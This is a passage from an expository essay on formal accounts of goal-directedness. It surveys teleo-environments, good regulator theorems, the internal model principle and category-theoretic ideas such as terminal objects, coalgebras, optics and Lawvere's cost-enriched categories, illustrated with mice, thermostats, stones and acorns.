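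Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that a similar problem remains even when the observer knows the goal. They assume that the agent chooses the best action according to its own model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of every action in familiar conditions. In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects the disease. If the patients start taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure, two internal models that fit all the earlier observations can lead the system to choose opposite treatments. The observer can rule out more choices if the new condition was already common in the earlier observations.

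In Rajcic and Søgaard's last example, two mice are after the same cheese, and each sees the other's decision while making its own. The arrows then form a loop, which this kind of causal model does not allow. The loop disappears if each mouse reacts to the other's previous step, which is also more realistic. To score one mouse, a modeller can treat the other as part of its surroundings, and needs to know only how the other mouse actually responds, without solving the whole game. The first mouse's score may still change when its rival's habits do, and the calculation could become impractically large. MacDermott and colleagues accept both as general limitations of their measure.

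### Is the score objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score describes only how well a modelling framework fits a system. They don't think looking inside the system would help. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance, so Rajcic and Søgaard infer that goals are not directly encoded.

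That inference is too strong, because very different weights can produce the same behaviour and a simple classifier may miss what they have in common. Researchers have had more success examining a network's activity while it runs. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a language model navigating a grid. They recovered a rough map from the model's internal activity, including its own position and the goal's, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. This lets an observer judge a move by what the system represents as well as by where things really are. The method would help with the mouse in the empty corridor if researchers could read a mouse's map this way.

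Dennett also uses the phrase "in the eye of the beholder" in his essay, but he rejects the idea. He imagines Martians who can predict the motion of every particle on Wall Street without attributing beliefs to anyone. He argues that they would still miss a real pattern, because a broker could place the same order with many different finger movements. People can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works is, in his words, "perfectly objective". He allows that two rival interpretations of a person might work equally well, with no further fact to decide between them.

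His reply applies to the mouse's score. Any two observers who agree on the variables, options, utility function and conditions will calculate 0.19. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the mouse has no score independent of those choices, but that does not make the score a matter of opinion.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, compare such choices to a frame of reference. They argue that any measurement of agency depends on where the observer draws the system's boundary, which causal variables the observer uses, which goals count as meaningful and which changes count as adapting. They leave open how to choose a frame. Physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another, but nobody has a rule for converting a mouse's score for cheese into its score for food, so an observer who wants both scores also has to test the mouse with another food, such as bread.

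## Teleo-environments and the result that any system can be assigned a goal

To judge how well a mouse pursues cheese, an observer has to know how the mouse's moves affect what it gets. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, don't require that knowledge. They start from a system's behaviour and look for any combination of goal and surroundings that would make the behaviour perfect. The surroundings may be imaginary, because an animal can act sensibly on false beliefs. Because any such combination is allowed, every system, even a stone, has at least one goal that fits its behaviour exactly.

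### A hidden signal of success

In this framework, at each time step the system produces one of a finite set of outputs and receives one of a finite set of inputs. Its policy gives the probability of each output after every possible history. Two systems with the same policy count as the same, even if their internal workings differ. The set of all such behaviours forms a machine that category theorists call terminal. McGregor and colleagues assume that the observer knows the whole policy, including how the system would respond to inputs it has never received.

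A *teleo-environment* is an imagined counterpart to the system. It takes in the system's outputs and sends back inputs, and at each step it also produces a signal that marks success or its absence. The system never receives this signal. Let S(π, ε) be the probability that policy π achieves success at least once in teleo-environment ε. The policy is optimal if

S(π, ε) ≥ S(π′, ε) for every policy π′

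Only the first success counts. If π is optimal for ε, an observer may attribute to the system a belief that its surroundings behave like ε and a goal of succeeding there.

Teleo-environments make it easy to describe a salmon that swims home to a dried-up stream. Its behaviour could be optimal in an imagined river that still leads to the stream, where reaching the stream counts as success. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, by contrast, depends on what a system's actions can actually bring about.

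### A goal for a stone

Every system trivially has some goal in this framework. In what McGregor and colleagues call the doom environment, success never occurs, whatever the system does, so all policies have the same success probability, zero, and all are optimal. A teleo-environment *specifies* a policy if that policy is the only optimal one. This is a stricter condition, and the doom environment does not meet it for any policy.

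A stone meets even this condition. Suppose it can output a (lie still) or b (move), and always outputs a, in an environment where each step has a ½ probability of success until the first b, and none afterwards. The stone's probability of having succeeded after n steps is 1 − (½)ⁿ, which approaches 1. A system that moves at the third step succeeds with probability 7/8, because it has only three chances, the last at the same moment as the move. A system that has a 1 per cent chance of moving at the first step, and otherwise never moves, succeeds with probability 0.995. Only the stone's policy reaches 1, so the stone behaves exactly like an agent that wants to succeed and believes that moving would end its chances of success.

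McGregor, timorl and Virgo prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) that the same construction works for every deterministic policy. The system keeps its chance of success until it does something the policy would not do. The environment must send every possible sequence of inputs with nonzero probability. Otherwise, a policy that differed only in its response to an input that never came would do equally well. Success must also not be certain at any step, because the system could then do anything afterwards without reducing its chance of success.

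The recipe fails for random policies. A mouse that tosses a coin at the first junction and then follows fixed rules is a mixture of two deterministic mice, one that turns left and one that turns right. Its success probability is the average of theirs, so at least one of them does at least as well. The coin-tossing mouse can therefore be one of several optimal mice but never the only one. McGregor and colleagues extend this argument to all random policies, which gives their main result that a system is the unique optimum for some teleo-environment if and only if it is deterministic.

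That is an odd place to draw a line if the aim is to find purposes, because it groups the stone with a perfect cheese-seeker and excludes a mouse that goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The formalism also provides no way to identify a fault. A thermostat that has jammed with the heater off is uniquely optimal for an environment in which success depends on leaving the heater off. Optimal control has a similar problem when any cost function is allowed. McGregor and colleagues call their theorem "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for anyone hoping to recognise agents by some special feature of their behaviour.

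### Acting as if success had not come

If an observer attributes beliefs to a system, those beliefs should change sensibly as the system receives new inputs. McGregor and colleagues prove that such beliefs can do so, though the way they change has an unusual feature. The case of a castaway on an island illustrates this feature, using probabilities from one of their abstract examples.

The castaway wants a ship to see a signal at least once, and fires a flare that a passing ship sees with probability 0.9. If the ship sees the flare, it waits off the north beach. Otherwise it sails past the south beach. The castaway can't see the ship in the dark, and has one lamp, which is visible only to a ship off the beach where the lamp is placed. Given everything the castaway has observed, the ship is probably to the north. But a ship there has already seen the flare, so a lamp on the north beach wouldn't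 make success more likely. Putting the lamp on the south beach raises the probability of success from 0.9 to 1.

The castaway should therefore act as if the ship were certainly to the south, which is the belief Bayes's rule gives if one also assumes that the flare failed. In general, if a policy is optimal for some teleo-environment, then after a given series of inputs and outputs, the rest of the policy is optimal for an updated environment. The observer gets this environment by conditioning on those inputs and outputs and on success not having occurred yet. McGregor and colleagues call this updating *value-laden filtering*. The proof is a version of Bellman's reasoning. If a better continuation existed, the system could have switched to it after that history and improved its overall chances, so the original policy would not have been optimal.

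An observer can instead use ordinary Bayesian updating by changing the goal. In a second teleo-environment, the ship moves in the same way but the signal marks only the first sighting as a success. The castaway can now believe that the ship is probably to the north and still put the lamp on the south beach, because a second sighting is worthless. The same behaviour fits a castaway who is sure that the ship is to the south and one who is 90 per cent sure that it is to the north. Teleo-environments combine beliefs and goals, and behaviour alone doesn't show how to separate the beliefs from the goals.

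### The absent-minded driver

Limits on memory change both results. In McGregor and colleagues' version of a problem that Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published in 1997, a driver on a motorway with endless identical exits needs to take the second one. The driver has no memory, so can't tell how many exits have gone by. A driver who always continues or always turns off never succeeds. One who continues at each exit with probability p takes the second exit with probability p(1 − p), which is highest at p = ½, so the best memoryless driver tosses a coin at every exit and succeeds a quarter of the time.

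Here a random policy is the unique optimum because it is compared only with other memoryless policies. But beliefs no longer update properly. Once the driver has passed the first exit, the best action in the updated environment is to turn at the next one, but the driver still tosses a coin. McGregor and colleagues show that value-laden filtering works if, for any two permitted policies, it is also permitted to follow the first until a particular history occurs and then continue as the second would. Memoryless policies don't meet this condition, because a driver who can't tell histories apart can't switch when a particular one occurs.

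### Reading beliefs into internal states

An earlier paper in the same programme, *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022), uses an *interpretation map* to assign each of a system's internal states a belief about hidden features of the world. When an input changes the internal state, the new state's belief must be the one Bayes's rule gives. The system's outputs must also be the best actions given its beliefs and some reward attributed to it.

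One of their examples is a machine whose internal state is a number m between 0 and 1. It receives input 1 or 2, and outputs 1 if m is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise. The observer interprets m as the probability that a hidden variable is 1 rather than 2. If m is 0 and input 1 arrives, the machine's rule changes m to 0.25. In the attributed world, the variable was certainly 2, and output 1 makes its next value equally likely to be 1 or 2. Input 1 then has a probability of 0.2 if the new value is 1 and 0.6 if it is 2. By Bayes's rule, the probability that the new value is 1 is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3), which is also 0.25.

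The hidden variable need not exist. Biehl and Virgo require only that the attributed beliefs and actions be consistent with each other, whereas Dennett asks whether attributing beliefs improves prediction. Consistency is easier to check mathematically, provided one already knows how the machine works inside. But a consistency test drops Dennett's reason for not attributing beliefs to a lectern, which is that doing so doesn't improve prediction.

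### Must a regulator have a model?

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem that seemed to give beliefs a firmer basis. Its title states that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Their regulator responds to a disturbance in the way that makes the outcome as predictable as possible. If several responses to the same disturbance lead to the same outcome, a designer can keep one and drop the rest. The response is then a function of the disturbance, and Conant and Ashby count this function as a model.

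As Thobani points out in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (2024), the proof shows only that some good regulator has this form, not that all do. The definition is also very weak. Thobani imagines a green that slopes so that every putt ends in the hole. A putter fixed at 63 degrees regulates the outcome perfectly. Its angle is a constant function of the hole's position, so it meets the definition, although nobody would call the putter a model of where the hole is.

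Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, obtain a theorem about every good regulator by changing what counts as a model. The observer first chooses which combined states of the system and its surroundings are good. The system is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set R of good combined states that the pair never leaves once inside it. The observer then defines the belief that goes with each internal state x as

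ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}

In words, a system in state x "believes" that its surroundings are in one of the states that R pairs with x.

A simple thermostat shows how this works. The room warms by one degree per step while the thermostat is heating and cools by one degree while it is off. The thermostat turns off when it reads 21 °C and on when it reads 19 °C. The good states are those with a temperature from 19 to 21 °C.

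| Thermostat now | Room now | Room next | Thermostat next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating | 19 °C | 20 °C | Heating |
| Heating | 20 °C | 21 °C | Off |
| Off | 21 °C | 20 °C | Off |
| Off | 20 °C | 19 °C | Heating |

These four combinations lead only to each other, so they can serve as R. The thermostat's heating state is interpreted as a belief that the room is at 19 or 20 °C, and its off state as a belief that the room is at 20 or 21 °C. If the thermostat is heating and then reads 21 °C, a perfect reasoner would conclude that the room is at exactly 21 °C, but the thermostat switches to the off state, whose belief is vaguer. Virgo and colleagues allow a system to forget information in this way, but not to rule out any possibility consistent with both its earlier belief and the new reading.

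Virgo and colleagues prove that every good regulator has beliefs of this kind and that, according to those beliefs, its goal is always satisfied. The proof is short because the beliefs are R in another form. For the same reason, the theorem also applies to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one internal state, so its "belief" never changes, however complicated its surroundings are. They contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue and affect where the detective looks next. They call the doorstop's model trivial but don't yet have a measure of how trivial a model is.

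### Controllers that cancel a disturbance

Control theory has a related result, the *internal model principle*. An example is the extra term that lets a thermostat make up for an open window. The term settles at the value that cancels the draught and stays there because the draught is constant, so it acts as a very simple internal model of the draught. To cancel a disturbance that rises and falls daily, the controller would need to generate a daily rhythm itself.

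*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) examines the assumptions behind a general version of the principle. The controller must bring the whole system into the target states and keep it there, and must then run without responding to outside input. Under these assumptions, the controller's states follow a simplified version of the whole system, including the controller itself. To show that the controller models the environment alone, one must also assume that each environment state occurs with exactly one state of the whole system.

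Baltieri and colleagues find this last assumption hard to motivate. They also note that many controllers break the rule about outside input, since a controller that keeps a noisy room within a margin of its target has to keep responding. In the comments on *The Internal Model Principle*, an explanation on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked whether the theorem assumes its conclusion. The reply was that this sounded about right, although the theorem's proponents hold that working controllers naturally meet the assumptions.

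Baltieri and colleagues show that, when the assumptions hold, an observer can interpret the controller as a limited kind of Bayesian reasoner, one whose beliefs change on a fixed schedule regardless of what it observes.

Thobani argues that the principle's definition of a model even covers a rock on a beach. Suppose the waves alternate between high and low. If the first wave is high, it throws the rock up the beach, and if it is low, it drags the rock to the seabed. The rock then stays where it is, and regular radioactive emissions inside it serve as a clock. Anyone who knows the rock's location and whether the clock shows an even or odd time can work out the height of the current wave. The wave is high when the rock's state is "beach, even" or "seabed, odd", and low otherwise. Grouped this way, the rock's states mirror the waves, although no wave after the first affects the rock.

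Thobani would require a model to make predictions that an agent can use to guide its behaviour. This excludes the rock, which does nothing with the correspondence, and a bicycle's suspension spring, whose length follows the height of the ground. Virgo and colleagues' theorem suggests a different response, which is to accept that all regulators have models and add that some of the models are trivial. They don't present this as a reply to Thobani. It saves the slogan but concedes most of Thobani's point, because learning that a brain "has a model" in this sense tells us no more than learning that a doorstop has one.

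### What a goal has to add

McGregor and colleagues regard the large number of possible attributions as a strength. In their view, an observer chooses whether to treat a system as an agent and which beliefs and goals to attribute to it. Virgo and colleagues similarly say that the good states are part of how the observer treats the system, not a physical property of it.

The theorems are compatible with this view but don't establish it. Some curve passes through any set of points, yet astronomers don't conclude that the shape of a planet's orbit is a matter of choice. They look for a curve that also predicts where the planet will be next. The teleo-environment that specifies the stone can't predict anything new, because whoever constructs it must put the stone's entire policy into it. Similarly, someone who has watched a mouse run through 20 mazes can't construct such an environment for a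 21st without already knowing which way the mouse will turn. A teleo-environment in which success means reaching the cheese does predict the turns, given the layout of the maze. This supports a different reading of the theorems, on which optimality alone isn't enough for having a goal.

McGregor and colleagues accept part of this. They say their framework has no way to rank attributions, and they doubt that it will often be useful to explain a real agent as believing it must act exactly as it does. They suspect that bounded rationality is the answer. But limits on the system's abilities can't exclude the stone by themselves. In the stone's own teleo-environment, its policy succeeds with probability 1 and every other policy does worse, so its policy remains the unique optimum in any restricted class that includes it. To exclude the stone, the limits would have to apply to the environments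 that an observer may attribute.

Requiring those environments to be simple isn't enough either, since "success remains possible until the stone moves" is very simple. "The stone never moves" is at least as simple and makes the same predictions without a goal, so a test for goals has to consider mechanical descriptions too, as Orseau and colleagues' test for agents and devices does. McGregor and colleagues' theorem shows why that test needs limits or penalties on the goals it considers, and the test's results depend on which limits or penalties the observer chooses. Most reasonable choices would give the same answer for a mouse that finds the cheese in maze after maze, but the choice could change the answer for a borderline case such as a thermostat.

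## Terminal objects, final coalgebras and costs in category theory

Teleo-environments let an observer assign a goal to any system, because the observer may invent both the surroundings and the standard of success. Category theory, which studies mathematical objects through the arrows between them, seems to leave less room for invention, because many of its definitions pick out an object by how every other object relates to it. A *terminal object*, also called a *final object*, for instance, receives exactly one arrow from every object. LessWrong's *category theory* explains that an object defined in this way is in a sense the "best" of its kind.

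The attempt to identify a process's final cause with the terminal object of some category fails, but how it fails shows what a better proposal would need. The attempt is an experiment with the mathematics and not an established theory, since reference works define terminal objects without mentioning goals.

### An acorn drawn with arrows

*Categorical Models in Control Theory & Reinforcement Learning* (Rodríguez Sakamoto, 2025) introduces a category as a graph with extra rules. The points of the graph are objects and its arrows are *morphisms*. Two arrows placed end to end compose into one arrow, and the bracketing of a longer chain does not affect the result. Every object also has an identity arrow, which leaves any arrow it is composed with unchanged.

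Suppose an acorn can send up a shoot on either side of a stone, and either shoot can become an oak. If different routes count as different morphisms, two morphisms lead from acorn to oak, so the oak isn't terminal. If the modeller instead records only whether one state can lead to another, there is one morphism from acorn to oak, and the oak is terminal. But if a squirrel can eat the acorn, the category gains a state with no morphism to the oak, and the oak is no longer terminal.

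| What the category records | Morphisms from seed to oak | Terminal object |
|---|---|---|
| Every route | 2 | None |
| Reachability only | 1 | Oak |
| Reachability, with "eaten" added | 1 | None |
| Reachability, with "eaten" and "dead" added | 1 | Dead |

The first two rows handle compensation badly. A seed that can go round the stone on either side compensates better than a seed with only one way up, yet the extra route disqualifies the oak in the first row. The oak qualifies in the second row only because the category no longer represents the two routes separately. The third row fails the test of failure, because the possibility that a squirrel eats an acorn removes the goal from every acorn, including those that grow. In the last row, oaks and eaten acorns both end up dead, so death becomes the goal, as it did when the target was a stationary distribution.

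A mouse in a maze shows another difficulty. If the corridors are open in both directions, the mouse can get from any place to any other, so every place is terminal. This is consistent with the rule, stated in nLab's *terminal object*, that terminal objects are unique up to isomorphism, because places that can reach each other count as isomorphic. But it means that being terminal does not distinguish the cheese's location from a blind alley. If the modeller instead draws arrows only where the system actually goes, the bottom of a bowl is terminal for a ball, and the discrimination test fails.

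We can keep both routes and still make the oak terminal if the objects are routes into the oak instead of states: seed through A, seed through B, shoot A onwards, shoot B onwards, and "already an oak". An arrow leads from one route to another if the first consists of some steps followed by the second. Each of the five routes then has exactly one arrow to "already an oak". Category theorists call this a *slice category*, and its terminal object represents the oak whether or not squirrels exist. But it follows directly from the definitions that the same construction works for any object of any category, so being terminal in this sense is trivial. For example, the routes into "eaten" form a category in which "already eaten" is terminal.

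### The one-point set

In the category of sets, the objects are sets and the morphisms are functions. The terminal objects are the sets with exactly one element, because a function from any set to a one-element set can only send everything to that element, so there is only one such function. *Final object*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, describes the general concept as a formal version of this property.

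That function discards all information about its input. For example, if a mouse makes 20 runs and each ends either at the cheese or somewhere else, there are more than a million possible records of its behaviour. The function to a one-point set sends them all to the same point, so nobody could tell from the point whether the mouse had ever found the cheese. The one-point set is "best" only in the sense that every set has exactly one function to it.

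Reversing every arrow in a category turns a terminal object into an *initial* one, which has exactly one arrow to every object. In the acorn's reachability category, the seed is initial and the oak is terminal, so reversing the arrows swaps their roles. The definition of a terminal object therefore gives no reason to say that the seed exists for the sake of the oak rather than the oak for the sake of the seed.

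### Final behaviours that never end

The word "final" is used differently and more usefully in the theory of machines. A *coalgebra*, in one simple case, is a set of states, each of which determines an output and a next state. A morphism between two such machines maps each state of one to a state of the other so that the outputs and next states agree.

The thermostat that switches at 19 °C and 21 °C, together with its room, cycles through four states, in which the heater is on, on, off and off. Another machine has all the infinite streams of "on" and "off" as its states. Each stream outputs its first symbol, and the next state is the rest of the stream. A morphism from the thermostat to this machine has to send the thermostat's first state to the stream that repeats "on, on, off, off" forever, because each successive output fixes the next symbol. It has to send the second state to the stream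 that repeats "on, off, off, on". Every machine with these outputs has exactly one morphism to the machine of streams, which makes that machine the *final coalgebra*.

"Final" is therefore a logical term, not a temporal one. The unique morphism sends each state to its complete behaviour, which has no last step. This behaviour also leaves out how the machine works. A clockwork timer that turns a heater on for two steps and off for two has the same stream as the thermostat, though the timer would not respond to an open window.

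Adding inputs separates the thermostat from the timer. Virgo (2023), in *Unifilar Machines and the Adjoint Structure of Bayesian Filtering*, studies machines whose output may be random but whose next state depends only on the present state, the output and the input. Virgo proves that a terminal machine exists when each probability distribution has finitely many possible outcomes. Each of its states is a rule giving the probabilities of output sequences for every sequence of inputs, where no output depends on later inputs. The thermostat and the timer map to different states because only the thermostat's output probabilities depend on the temperature reading.

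After each step, the terminal machine moves to the behaviour that remains. For example, suppose two mice each turn left or right with equal probability on their first run. The first mouse then repeats its choice forever, while the second chooses again with equal probability on every run. If both turn left on the first run, the probability that each turns left again is its probability of two lefts in a row divided by its probability of a left on the first run. This is ½ ÷ ½, or 1, for the first mouse and ¼ ÷ ½, or ½, for the second.

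Virgo calls the terminal machine an "object of behaviours", which fits because it includes every behaviour without ranking them. A jammed thermostat maps to it just as a working one does. McGregor and colleagues define their policies as elements of a final coalgebra of this kind, but they still have to add the goal separately, through the success signal of a teleo-environment.

A terminal machine does not always exist. Virgo considers devices that receive any real number and answer yes or no at random. Even a device without memory needs a rule that gives the probability of "yes" for each real number, and in the standard setting for continuous probability, no space can contain all such rules. If having a goal depended on a terminal machine existing, a thermostat could lose its goal when someone replaced its digital sensor with a continuous one.

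### Ellerman's universals

A terminal object is the simplest case of a *universal property*, which in general requires that exactly one arrow of a certain kind exist. Ellerman (2013), in *Determination through Universals*, applies richer universal properties to biology. His opening example, from the immunologist Peter Medawar, compares a record player with a jukebox that already holds every record. Both play the same music, but the player's instructions come from outside, on the record someone puts on it, while pressing a button on the jukebox only selects among instructions already inside.

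In Ellerman's scheme, X is something in the environment, A is an organism, and d is an influence of X on A. A universal F(X) stands between them, and for every d there must be exactly one internal arrow, f, such that

X → F(X) → A

has the same effect as d. The immune system is one of his main cases. Biologists once assumed that a foreign molecule instructed the body how to build an antibody against it. On the later theory, to which Niels Jerne contributed, the body makes a huge variety of antibodies in low concentrations, and the foreign molecule selects the ones that fit, which then multiply. Ellerman describes natural selection in the same way.

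He reverses the scheme for action, so that an arrow from inside the organism passes through a universal on its way out. This internal arrow turns mere behaviour into intentional action. He also applies the reversed scheme to development. The gene *eyeless*, for example, triggers the building of an eye only because other genes have evolved to respond to it, and a stem cell becomes one of many cell types depending on the chemical signals it receives.

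Ellerman's account of action is the part closest to final causes, but the universal property undermines it. Since there is exactly one internal arrow for every outward behaviour, even a knee jerk has a matching "intentional" arrow. Whether a kick was intended depends on which path the body physically used, but the equation sets the two paths equal. Ellerman doesn't discuss this consequence, though he allows that the outward behaviour could be a reflex.

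Ellerman acknowledges that the application is not exact in the way that calculus is in physics. Recursion is an exact case, since a first number and a rule, such as 3 and "add 2", determine exactly one sequence (3, 5, 7 and so on). The immune system lacks the required uniqueness because several different antibodies can bind the same molecule, and Ellerman puts "universal" in quotation marks when he describes the variety of antibodies. The contrast between selecting and instructing matters a great deal in immunology, but category theory isn't needed to explain it, as Medawar could do so by using a jukebox as an example.

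### Goals as selection relations

In *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics*, Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues (2021) represent an agent's goals explicitly with a *selection relation*, a set of pairs (x, k). Here x is a move, and k is a context that gives the outcome of every move the agent could make. A pair belongs to the relation if the agent counts x as a good move in context k. The standard example is argmax, which contains (x, k) if no other move has a better outcome than x in context k.

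They apply the idea to games, but it also suits a mouse in a corridor. If the cheese is on the left, k gives 1 for left and 0 for right, and argmax accepts only left. A right turn is then a mistake by the mouse's own standard. Most of the earlier formalisms could not meet the test of error this well. In an empty corridor both moves give 0, so argmax accepts both. A different relation, which accepts a move only if it yields at least 1, accepts neither. Both relations fit a mouse that wants cheese, but only the stricter one represents finding none as a disappointment.

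This freedom creates the usual problem that very simple objects can count as goal-directed. A relation that accepts lying still in every context fits a stone, and one that accepts whichever position is lowest fits a ball. Capucci and colleagues would probably accept this, because they regard agency as a property of the model of a system, not of the system itself.

Their framework is more useful when there are several agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. If each player has an argmax relation, a rule called the *Nash product* combines the two relations, accepting a pair of moves only if each is a best reply to the other. It accepts only mutual defection, with a payoff of 0 for both. With the same payoffs, if a single agent makes both choices and maximises the total, the only accepted pair is mutual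 cooperation, with a total of 4. A biologist could use the same method to compare cells that each maximise their own growth with a tissue that maximises the growth of the whole, but would still have to find out which description was true.

### Optics and the backward step

Categorical cybernetics links choices to their consequences with an *optic*, a morphism with two parts. The forward part maps one state to another and stores information for the backward part, which combines it with a value that comes back. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics*, explain that for a fixed policy, composing a value estimate with a suitable optic carries out one step of Bellman's equation.

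Suppose the policy of the frog under the jar is to swim down to the rim and then up to the surface. From the top of the jar, the forward part moves to the rim and stores the step's cost of 1. The backward part receives the current estimate for the rim and adds the stored 1. If every estimate starts at 0, one round gives 1 for the top, 1 for the rim and 0 for the surface. A second round gives the correct values of 2, 1 and 0.

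Bellman's equation can also be used to improve the policy, by choosing the best action under the current estimates. *Value Iteration is Optic Composition* (2022) describes one classical algorithm that repeats the value step until the estimates settle and only then changes the policy, and another that alternates the two steps. Rodríguez Sakamoto's thesis proves that the policy step is not an optic. Intuitively, this is because an optic's backward part receives the value of the state its forward part reached, whereas choosing well requires the values of states it might have reached instead.

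This limit is unfortunate for an account of final causes. The frog swims down *in order to* reach the air because swimming down is better than staying where it is. The policy step makes that comparison, while the optic evaluates a plan that someone has already supplied.

Optics also describe many processes that need not serve a goal, and the two-way pattern is the same whether or not they do. Smithe (2021), in *Cyber Kittens, or Some First Steps Towards Categorical Cybernetics*, proves that Bayesian updates compose in this pattern. In the earlier mouse example, a cat was equally likely to be near or far, and the probability of a rustle was 0.8 with the cat near and 0.2 with it far. Suppose a nerve cell fires with probability 0.9 after a rustle and 0.1 without one. If the cell fires, the mouse can first infer that there was a rustle, with probability 0.9, and then that the cat is near, with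 probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.74. Applying Bayes's rule to the whole chain gives the same answer. Smithe uses this result to bring two versions of active inference into the same framework as games. Capucci and colleagues also use optics to describe the training of neural networks, with predictions going forwards and corrections coming back.

### Arrows with a cost

The acorn's category could record every route or only whether a route existed. The mathematician William Lawvere found something in between, though for a different purpose. During a lecture in 1967, he noticed that the triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct way, resembles the rule for composing arrows. Lawvere (1973), in *Metric Spaces, Generalized Logic, and Closed Categories*, developed this into a theory that replaces the set of arrows from x to y with a single number, A(x,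 y), between zero and infinity. The numbers have to satisfy two conditions:

A(x, x) = 0

A(x, y) + A(y, z) ≥ A(x, z)

The first replaces identity arrows and the second replaces composition. Mathematicians call the result an *enriched category*. In a 2002 commentary, Lawvere interprets the number as the cost or work of getting from one point to another, with zero meaning "already achieved" and infinity "unattainably expensive". He doesn't require the cost to be the same in both directions.

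Lawvere was writing about geometry and analysis, but extending his costs to an acorn solves most of the problems with treating the oak as a terminal object. Suppose one shoot takes 3 units of energy to produce and 4 more to become an oak, while another takes 2 and then 6. The routes cost 7 and 8, so A(seed, oak) is the lower cost, 7. If a slab blocks the first shoot, the cost rises to 8 but stays finite. The cost from "eaten" to the oak is infinite, but this no longer affects the other acorns. The oak can also be the end of both routes without the routes being equal.

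The earlier reachability category remains as a special case. Lawvere (2005), in *Taking Categories Seriously*, describes a conversion that counts every finite cost as "possible" and only infinity as "impossible", which keeps the arrow from seed to oak. A stricter conversion deletes that arrow because it counts only zero as possible, and so admits, in his words, "only those projects that cost no effort".

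If we fix the second place as a goal, g, then A(x, g) gives the least cost of reaching g from each x. For the frog, this function is the cost-to-go. The triangle inequality gives half of Bellman's equation, that a first step followed by the best continuation can't cost less than A(x, g). The other half is that some first step, followed by the best continuation, costs exactly A(x, g). This holds for the frog and the acorn because their costs add up along steps, but Lawvere's two conditions don't guarantee it. A table of air fares can satisfy both conditions even if every journey with a change costs more than the direct flight.

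Lawvere's rule for combining two sets of costs contains the missing minimisation. If φ(b, a) is the cost of getting from b to a, and ψ(c, b) the cost of getting from c to b, then the combined cost is

(ψ∘φ)(c, a) = min over b of [ψ(c, b) + φ(b, a)]

Lawvere uses an infimum, which also covers costs that approach a lowest value without reaching it. When the only costs are zero and infinity, this rule reduces to ordinary logic, in which c leads to a if c leads to some b that leads to a. In his 2002 commentary, he names the general operation after Bellman and Werner Fenchel.

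The same rule applies to goals that allow near misses. The walker who stopped at 0.9 instead of 1 had a time limit, so each object must combine a place and a time. Walking a distance d in time t costs d²/(2t), and reaching an earlier time costs infinity, which is a good reason not to require costs to be symmetric. The penalty for finishing at y was 4.5(y − 1)². Minimising the sum of the two costs, y²/2 + 4.5(y − 1)², gives y = 0.9 and a total of 0.45, as before.

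However, this success doesn't depend on terminal objects. A(x, g) is defined for every g, so the cost of being eaten is as well defined as the cost of becoming an oak. Objects that are terminal in the enriched sense are almost the reverse of what a theory of purpose needs. Lawvere draws an arrow from one cost to another when the first is at least as large, so zero is the terminal object among costs. A terminal object of an enriched category must therefore have zero cost to reach from anywhere. The oak doesn't qualify, because growing takes energy. The bottom of the ball's bowl does qualify if the only cost is lifting the ball, since rolling down requires no lifting. This definition excludes every end that takes work to reach, whereas Deacon and García-Valdecasas made work a mark of target-directed processes and, by coincidence, called the other kind "terminal".

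### What category theory adds

None of the calculations for the frog, the walker and the acorn require category theory, and Bellman did similar ones without it. McGregor and colleagues say they could also have proved their theorems without coinduction, the method of reasoning about endless objects that goes with final coalgebras. They chose it for its elegance and because it makes clear how one behaviour turns into the next.

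Composition is the most obvious benefit. An engineer can replace the second half of the walker's journey with a single penalty at the halfway point, about 0.82(x − 1)², then solve the first half alone and still get a total of 0.45. Rodríguez Sakamoto proves a general theorem of this kind for the Riccati equation, which solves control problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. The theorem covers dynamics that change over time. He also admits that a treatment detailed enough to be useful to engineers may seem inelegant to category theorists.

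Category theory also lets researchers apply results from one subject to another. UC Riverside's *lecture 31* notes that any general theorem about enriched categories applies both to reachability and to Lawvere's distances. Virgo gives an example closer to the study of agents. The Kalman filter, which engineers use to track moving vehicles, for example, stores only an average and a measure of uncertainty instead of a full probability distribution. Statisticians use similar shortcuts, called conjugate priors, to update beliefs about an unknown quantity. Virgo shows that both come from one construction, in which a morphism maps the small machine that uses the shortcut to an ideal Bayesian reasoner and guarantees that the shortcut loses nothing the reasoner needs.

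The categorical view occasionally suggests a better definition. Lawvere wanted to define a translation, such as sliding a sheet of paper without turning it, for any space with distances. He first tried defining it as a motion that moves every point equally far, but found a space of five points where one such motion followed by another doesn't move every point equally far. The distinction between finite and infinite cost led him to require only that there be a finite limit on how far any point moves. When distances are symmetric, one translation in this sense followed by another is always a translation.

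None of these benefits explains where a goal comes from. Lawvere's theorems apply equally to the cost of becoming an oak and the cost of being eaten by a squirrel, and a selection relation can accept either outcome. Someone who thinks the oak is the acorn's goal has to look to biology for the reason, such as natural selection or the way a seedling keeps itself alive. The biologist Robert Rosen pursued the second idea, using categorical diagrams to describe organisms that make their own parts.

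## Self-maintenance as the source of goals

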